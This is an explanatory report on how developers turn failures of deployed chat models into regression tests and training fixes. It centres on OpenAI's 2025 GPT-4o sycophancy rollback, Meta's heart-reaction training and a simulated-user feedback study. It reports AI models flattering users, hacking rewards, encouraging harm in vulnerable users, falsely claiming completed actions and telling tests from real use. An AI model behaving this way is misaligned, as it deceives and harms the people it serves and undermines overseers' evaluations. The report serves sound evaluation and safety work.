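# Turning Failures Found in Deployed AI Models into Regression Tests and Training Fixes

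## How deployed models are updated, tested and repaired

Developers keep changing chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, after release. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or alter the software around it, and any of these changes can fix one fault and introduce another. A *deployment failure* is undesired behaviour of a released AI system in real use, whether the model or the surrounding software causes it. Developers test each version before release, but some failures appear only in *production traffic*, the real conversations and tasks that users bring, because it contains requests that no tester thought of. Developers can turn such a failure into a repeatable test, and often into training material, so that later versions do not repeat it.

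### What an update changes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to convert text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* is all the later training that turns the base model into a chat model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training.

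Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

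Developers have to decide how much weight each reward signal gets. In the simplest scheme, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … (OpenAI gives no formula, so this is only an illustration). If accuracy has weight 0.8 and user approval 0.2, a blunt answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval gets 0.78, while a flattering answer that scores 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the totals become 0.66 and 0.72, and the flattering answer wins even though nobody decided to make the model less accurate. OpenAI also tries out many small adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate, so a fault that only the combination produces cannot show up before that stage.

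Other changes do not alter the weights. Developers can rewrite the *system prompt*, the instructions they place before every conversation, without any training. In April 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick posted a line that OpenAI had added to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent, apparently to stop the model from bringing up goblins; Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his post. Developers can also change the ordinary software around the model, such as search tools, memory of earlier conversations and content filters. This software can include a router, a program that chooses which model answers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes one that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user selected. A user who gets a bad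 answer cannot tell whether the model, the system prompt or the other software caused it.

### The checks before a release

An *offline evaluation* is a fixed set of test inputs that the developer runs on a model outside live use. OpenAI's sets cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. They are fast and repeatable, but they cover only what the people who assembled them thought to include. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, identifies two further weaknesses. First, test writers often pick prompts because they are hard or provocative, so the failure rate on a test is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary users. Second, a model can often tell a test from real use. When the researchers had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify whole transcripts, it labelled between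 98.9% and 100% of those from each traditional evaluation as evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. Much of that came from crude cues such as exam-style questions. The ability to spot a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but it leaves the possibility open.

Experts also test the new model by talking to it, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They can notice an odd tone that no score measures. But their judgment is subjective, and a vague unease is hard to defend when the scores are good.

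Safety evaluations check for specific harms, and some of them can block a launch. In spring 2025 OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, while its measurements of hallucination and deception served more to track progress. The company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch only after it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users that April.

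The last check is the *A/B test*, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and patterns of use. This is the only one of the four checks that involves real users before a full release, and it measures what they like, which can differ from what is good for them. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that such tests take days or weeks to give a clear result and reveal little about why a metric changed.

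Rare failures get past all of these checks because the samples are too small to reliably include them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations contains 0.1 such failures on average and has about a 10% chance, 1 − e^(−0.1), of containing at least one.

### The regression test in ordinary software

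Programmers have long responded to bugs found after release by writing *regression tests*, which check whether an old bug has come back. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database library, do not count a reported bug as fixed until they have added new tests that would expose it. They rerun these tests on later versions and have accumulated thousands of them over the years.

For a language model, the counterpart is the *regression evaluation*, an offline evaluation that the developer builds from past failures and reruns on each new version. Anthropic distinguishes it from a capability evaluation, which should start with a low pass rate so that the developer has something to improve. A regression evaluation's pass rate should stay close to 100%, and the developer should treat a drop as a warning.

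The routine also works quite well for the instructions and software around a model. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page on running such tests automatically after every change, recommends adding a permanent test for each incident in live use. In its worked example, an insurer's coding agent has an instruction not to record the full content of certain responses. Someone shortens the instructions and drops that line, which looks redundant because another safeguard already blocks fields marked as personal data. The regression test then fails because an unmarked free-text field contains a customer's name and telephone number, and the line is restored.

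Companies that build on somebody else's model also need such tests because the model can change. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports on Tursio, an enterprise search application whose prompts passed its whole test suite on one version of GPT-4. With the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Even that small loss is enough to break an automated release process that requires every test to pass. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), an older study of model updates, found that 58.8% of its combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy.

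### Where the analogy gives way

SQLite's tests work because the program gives the same output for the same input, its developers know what that output should be, and they can check every part of the code that a repair might affect. None of these conditions fully holds for language models.

A model normally picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt yields many different answers. Developers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the text can still vary. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions because of how the hardware groups requests. Special software removed the variation.

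A single pass is therefore weak evidence. If a failure appears in 10% of replies, a test of ten replies will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and it takes 29 replies to bring that chance below 5%. Scores on whole test suites also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, though nothing had changed between them. One-paragraph chat replies may well vary less, because these were long tasks in which early differences grow. Still, a two-point drop in a score after an update is weak evidence that the update made the model worse.

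People can disagree about whether a reply was too flattering or a refusal too cautious, whereas a database query has a right result. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a test case is good only if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether a reply breaks a stated constraint, for instance by leaking private data, without requiring particular wording.

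At scale, a *grader* does this work: a model with fixed instructions that labels each response as showing or not showing the failure. Automatic grading introduces its own errors. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grading marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and let the model work in less restrictive software. Even tests that grade every case correctly can push the model toward the wrong behavior. Anthropic found that testing only whether Claude searches the web when it should can lead to a model that searches for almost everything, so its team added questions that the model should answer from memory.

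**Repairs that reach unrelated behaviour.** Retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others, because they all depend on the same weights and retraining changes many of those at once. SQLite's tests exercise every branch in the core code in both directions, which gives its developers confidence that a change in one place has not broken another, but a model's weights have no such branches to test. The mentions of goblins in Codex are a harmless example of a change that spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces them to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and that training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5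 had started training before anyone found the cause.

Researchers call an answer that was right under the old version and wrong under the new one a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

NFR = Pr(new wrong | old right)

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often updated versions of small open models fail on inputs the old versions handled correctly. Every update they studied raised average accuracy. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor answers "howler monkey". On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. They looked for an easily computed warning sign, such as low confidence,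 that would predict these failures, but none worked across all tasks and updates.

Some of these flips will be due to chance, since Sheng and Lu took only one answer from each version. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the questions improved and 10.3% got worse. He used a low threshold, counting a change as real if the number of correct answers moved by at least two out of ten, but about 70% of the changed questions moved by four or more. A comparison based on one answer per version missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged fell below his threshold. These results come from new versions of small models, and a narrow repair to a large model may disturb much less. Developers still need a *retention set*, examples that the old model handled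 correctly, to find out what a repair has broken.

### From complaint to repair

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the company's process for improving how ChatGPT responds to mental distress. OpenAI defines the problem, measures it, checks its definitions with outside experts, and then retrains the model and changes the product. The last step is to keep iterating, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. By OpenAI's own measurement, an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 cut undesired responses in this area by 65% to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

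For a single failure, it helps to divide the work into smaller steps: noticing the failure, reproducing it, finding its cause, building the test, making the repair and verifying it. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant that has no reminder function to remind them at seven to put the bins out. The assistant replies that it has set a reminder, but none arrives.

After a few users complain, the developer runs a grader over a random sample of production traffic. Reminder requests make up 0.2% of all messages, and a fifth of the replies to them contain the false promise. The *prevalence* of the failure, its share of all production responses, is therefore 40 per 100,000. A test set of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would probably have contained no cases.

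To reproduce the failure, the team takes the *conversation prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including the user's message, and has the model reply to it 50 times under the original settings. Ten of the 50 replies promise a reminder, so a single attempt would have had an 80% chance of missing the fault.

Then the team looks for the cause by changing one thing at a time. The assistant still makes the false promise under a different system prompt, so the prompt's wording is not the cause. The team reviews the training and finds a reward signal that gave brief, confident confirmations higher scores than admissions that the assistant cannot do something.

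The test has 100 prefixes with differently worded reminder requests, each run ten times. The team adds 100 more from a sister product that has a reminder tool, where a confirmation is the right answer once the tool has run. Without these, a model that denied all its abilities would get full marks. The original complaint can also be a *red-team seed*, a real failure from which testers generate harder variants, such as one in which the user insists that the reminder worked yesterday.

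The developer repairs the fault in two stages. That same evening, the developer adds a line about reminders to the system prompt, a *stopgap* that cuts the failure rate from 20% of replies to 5%. If the latest update had introduced the fault, a *rollback* to the previous version would have been another option. Over the following weeks, the team corrects the reward signal, adds honest answers to the fine-tuning data and retrains the model.

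To verify the repair, the team runs the new model on the test and the retention set. The false promise now appears in 1% of replies on the test, and nothing has got worse on the retention set. The team can also run a *deployment simulation*, in which the unreleased model writes new replies to a representative sample of real conversation prefixes. After release, the team runs the same grader on production traffic again. If users still ask for reminders as often as before, the prevalence should be about 2 per 100,000. If they ask less often, the prevalence will fall whether or not the repair worked, so the team also checks the failure rate among the remaining reminder requests. The test stays in the suite for the next version.

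## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and training on user reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it has since described the failure in unusual detail. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short explanation within days, and the company followed it with a much longer post on 2 May. Most of what outsiders know comes from those two posts, although journalists later interviewed employees who remembered some of the events differently.

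### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle, and its release notes gave little detail.

Staff then spent two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paid users would probably follow that day.

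The new system prompt could have only a limited effect. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that the update was a new set of weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin's argument that instructions cannot simply switch off a habit learned in training. In August 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does.

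The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI called the April update HH internally and replaced it with GG, a version released in late March. It did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in math, science and coding. Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic fits this account. OpenAI's posts describe the restored version only as more balanced.

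### What the checks had shown

HH had been through all the usual checks. Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

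None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, included a rule against flattering users. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had already built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

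OpenAI said that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Employees gave the New York Times a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, recalled that the team had found HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated the user too lavishly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch.

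The two accounts may be compatible if the formal test reports mentioned only tone while the Slack discussion was more specific. But the difference affects the diagnosis. OpenAI lacked a way to name the problem if its testers felt only a vague unease, but if they had already named it, the company had the information and gave it too little weight.

OpenAI launched the model against its testers' judgment because the metrics were good and users in the trial had reacted well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), argued that testers should have a veto, and that if they collectively think a model feels wrong, the company should at least find out why before releasing it.

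### Who noticed the problem

OpenAI attributes the discovery to early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", without saying how much each contributed. Public posts suggest users played a larger role than this implies. On Friday 25 April, the day the rollout finished, an X user complained that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). OpenAI says the problem had become clear by 27 April, two days later.

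Complaints multiplied over the weekend. Nolan describes a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that the chatbot reassured another user who said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. Asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Some people deliberately wrote prompts that made them sound unintelligent, in effect a crude version of the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked, and still received heaps of praise.

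These written complaints probably did more than the ratings to expose the fault, because they came early and described the behaviour. A thumbs-up rate only measures whether people are pleased, and the A/B test had just shown that they were. OpenAI has not published its internal data, so outsiders cannot rule out that its own monitoring would have caught the problem by Sunday anyway. The complaints also came from a vocal minority and cannot be used to estimate how many conversations were affected.

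The user who complained on Friday used the word "lately", but HH had been out for a day at most, so the complaint may partly have been about GG. In March, Altman and other company leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to look into it. If the conversations described in those emails were early signs of the same fault, OpenAI had its first warning about a month before HH.

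The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, suggested why users might prefer a model in a trial and then hate it. She compared it to New Coke, the reformulated drink that Coca-Cola launched in 1985 after it had done well in taste tests. A flattering answer may well win a side-by-side comparison, she suggested, but people get sick of flattery when every answer contains it. This was a guess, and it doesn't fully fit the employees' account, in which HH also did better on daily return, which takes longer to measure than a single comparison. Perhaps most people did like HH, and the posts about it came from those who didn't.

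### The suspected cause

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings amplified the effect because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

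Employees gave the New York Times a simpler explanation, that they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked when training HH. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals, or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious test of its explanation.

It is also unclear how new the signal was. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the ratings had apparently never shaped the model in this way before, since OpenAI had been collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training. Both statements could be true if OpenAI used the ratings indirectly for earlier versions, for example to select training examples, and first used them directly as a reward when training HH, but this is only an inference.

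A small calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. With a weight of 1.0 on that signal, the candid reply leads by 0.30. The developer then considers three changes:

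- **Ratings:** a new signal with weight 0.4 predicts the user's thumbs rating. It scores the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.
- **Memory:** the model can refer to the user's earlier conversations, which makes the flattery more personal. The flattering reply's primary score rises to 0.65 and its predicted rating to 1.0.
- **Fresher data:** a new signal rewards up-to-date information. The two replies tie on it, but to make room for it the developer cuts the weight of the primary signal to 0.8.

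| Changes included | Lead of the candid reply |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Ratings | 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Memory | 0.25 |
| Fresher data | 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 |
| Ratings and memory | 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.01 |
| Ratings and fresher data | 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04 |
| Memory and fresher data | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 |
| All three | 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04 |

The flattering reply earns a higher reward than the candid one only when all three changes are combined. This is partly because the changes interact. Memory raises the predicted rating of the flattering reply, but this makes no difference until ratings count towards the reward. Once the flattering reply is ahead, training can turn even a tiny difference in reward into a strong habit.

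In the table, the ratings signal alone cut the original lead by two thirds. That drop could have warned a developer of the problem, but only if the test measured the gap between the two replies and not just which one won.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI did not publish an experiment on its thumbs signal, but researchers at Meta tested a similar signal on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model to earn "Love Reactions", the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They tried this because developers usually rely on paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and whose preferences may differ from the public's.

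Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The team collected a million examples, overrepresenting messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set, and trained a small model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then used its predictions as a reward when training a larger model, Llama 3 70B, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and trained three versions, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the setup differs slightly from the simple sum in the calculation above.

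In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the model with weight 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the model with weight 0.3 received 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the larger gain amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 prompts. The statistical evidence is very strong for the larger gain (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹) and modest for the smaller one (p ≈ 0.03).

As the models gained hearts, their helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and their safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the models gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss. They explain the losses by saying that the more training effort goes into pleasing users, the less is left for the other goals. Of the published evidence, this result comes closest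 to what OpenAI thinks happened to its primary signal, because the helpfulness and safety scores fell even though their weights stayed the same.

The most visible change the researchers saw in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

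The training also made the models say goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8% in the two trained versions. In some conversations, the version with weight 0.3 said goodbye at every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

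The testers found HH too eager to keep people talking, which is nearly the opposite fault. Training on reactions can apparently produce different faults, depending on which button people can press and when they tend to press it, and a developer may not know that in advance.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted heart score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to decide which models to release. Developers could reliably use it to stop the release of a model that users like less. But users in the trial liked HH more, so it would presumably have passed this check before OpenAI launched it. Han and colleagues also warn that the score mainly captures positive tone and that developers should use it only together with checks on facts, safety and helpfulness.

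### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-style feedback from simulated users and measured whether the models agreed with false or harmful ideas, which the Meta study does not measure. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, predates the Meta study and came out five months before the GPT-4o update.

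They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated the conversations. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to adjust the model towards the well-rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones. This method suits the data because it needs only a judgment of a single answer, while many other methods need two answers to compare. The researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

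The conversations were of four kinds. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as to return to drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they raised political questions.

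Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft. The booking assistant claimed it had made the booking, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The model agreed with even extreme political views. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

These first runs assumed that every user rewards bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it, and gave those users background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. Other differences in how users described themselves were enough to produce this effect, even without explicit labels of gullibility.

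The researchers ran two existing sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on their trained models. Even when all users had rewarded bad behaviour, the scores often barely differed from the original model's. When only 2% of users had, the scores did not differ at all. Language models acting as judges could recognise the blatant cases in the therapy and political conversations when given replies to the training prompts, but they often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice conversations.

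The most common criticism of OpenAI is that it should have had a sycophancy test. HH flattered people so openly and widely that even a basic test would probably have caught it. But a model that flatters only a small group of vulnerable users could pass a general benchmark. To catch it, the developer would need test conversations that resemble those users' own.

Two countermeasures gave mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the assistant stopped giving false confirmations but learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder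 to spot.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ChatGPT. Williams, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in all of their settings, and they ran no experiments with real people. One setting is particularly artificial, because users who follow the harmful advice always have a good experience afterwards. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of people who reward bad answers, and it is hard to believe that no such minority exists among hundreds of millions of users. They also cite a study with human participants in which training on annotators' approval produced similar but milder effects.

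Together, the two experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible. Meta's experiment used real users and found a clear relation between the weight given to their reactions and the change in the model's tone, but it did not measure sycophancy in the strict sense. The simulated experiment produced extreme sycophancy, but with artificial users. Neither shows that the thumbs signal was the deciding cause of HH's sycophancy.

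### What OpenAI promised

In the longer post, OpenAI committed to formally approving each model's behaviour before launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions if necessary, even when A/B test results looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model early, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, better test whether models follow the Model Spec, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

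Mowshowitz welcomed much of this but noted that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He thought they should be used only for assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom he quotes, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The technology executive Emmett Shear argued that gaming user ratings is worse than gaming a mathematics test, because the model learns to manipulate people instead of just producing some bad mathematics.

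Still, a company that ignored its users' ratings would lose a good source of information about its failures. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A compromise might be to limit how ratings are used. Han and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, rewarding a predicted heart reaction only when the reply also scores high on helpfulness, so that charm cannot make up for a poor answer.

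OpenAI's first post proposed a different remedy, to revise how it uses feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not define such satisfaction. If OpenAI measures it by whether people come back, the remedy may not help much, because HH reportedly did well on that measure. At Meta, too, users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, with ten percentage points more hearts associated with 8% higher odds. Less candid responses can increase both short-term pleasure and long-term use.

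### The repair in GPT-5

The lasting fix came with GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, 101 days after the rollback began. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) briefly describes how the company had the model reply to conversations representative of production traffic, scored each reply for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in post-training. This signal targeted sycophancy directly, after the April update had diluted the one that kept it down.

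The messages in the offline evaluation resembled production traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Offline sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 |

The fast model, gpt-5-main, has a sycophancy score 64% lower than GPT-4o's. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests on real traffic. It was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. This was a better use of an A/B test than in April, when OpenAI measured whether people liked the model instead of how often it flattered them.

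The offline and online figures are close, which is encouraging because it suggests that the test set captured much of what happens in ordinary use. But OpenAI made all of these measurements itself and called the online ones preliminary. It gave only relative changes for real traffic, so readers cannot tell whether sycophancy fell from 10% of replies or from 0.1%. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o version in use that summer, so the results do not directly show how far GPT-5 improved on HH. OpenAI also does not explain in the system card whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the test results would look better than they should.

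Some outside evidence supports this, although it concerns mental health more than flattery. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the New York Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still could not detect harmful patterns that develop over a long conversation.

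Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose among several personalities. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. According to employees who saw the message, he wrote that the safer model was not connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

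## How failures in live use are noticed

Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within about a day of the April update, but few deployment failures are so obvious. Besides reading complaints, developers can collect ratings, listen to staff who use the product, or search production traffic with software. Each of these methods misses some failures, and some methods miss the same ones.

### Ratings and replies from users

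Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons cost little and produce data from the first day of a release. Users click one and sometimes add a comment, which gives the developer an approval rate to compare across versions and a collection of conversations that users disliked. Ratings miss failures that users enjoy or don't notice.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give evidence that users like some failures. They studied conversations on Claude.ai in which the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The higher rate might partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. But the researchers also found users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for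 example by ending relationships. Most of these users still held those beliefs, so they would have had no reason to click thumbs-down.

Changes in ratings are also hard to interpret. In the same feedback data, risky conversations became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The models may have become worse, or different people may have started sending feedback.

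In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count the failures that users don't notice. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was clearly visible from what the user wrote, and the rest were mixed. Often the assistant had answered a different question from the one the user meant, or the user had accepted a confident wrong answer.

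The 79% figure probably overestimates how often users overlook failures. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no later chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. Failures were rarer but still mostly invisible, though the invisibility was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers.

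When users do object, they often do it in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations closely and found that more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Some of the rare praise came from people pleased that the model had answered a request it should have refused. The feedback was hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models would presumably do better.

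Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether user feedback gives a model information it could not work out alone. They took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant errors in them. In one illustration, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 answers that had received real user feedback.

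| Model making the repair | Answers | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | Real conversations | 26% | 53% |

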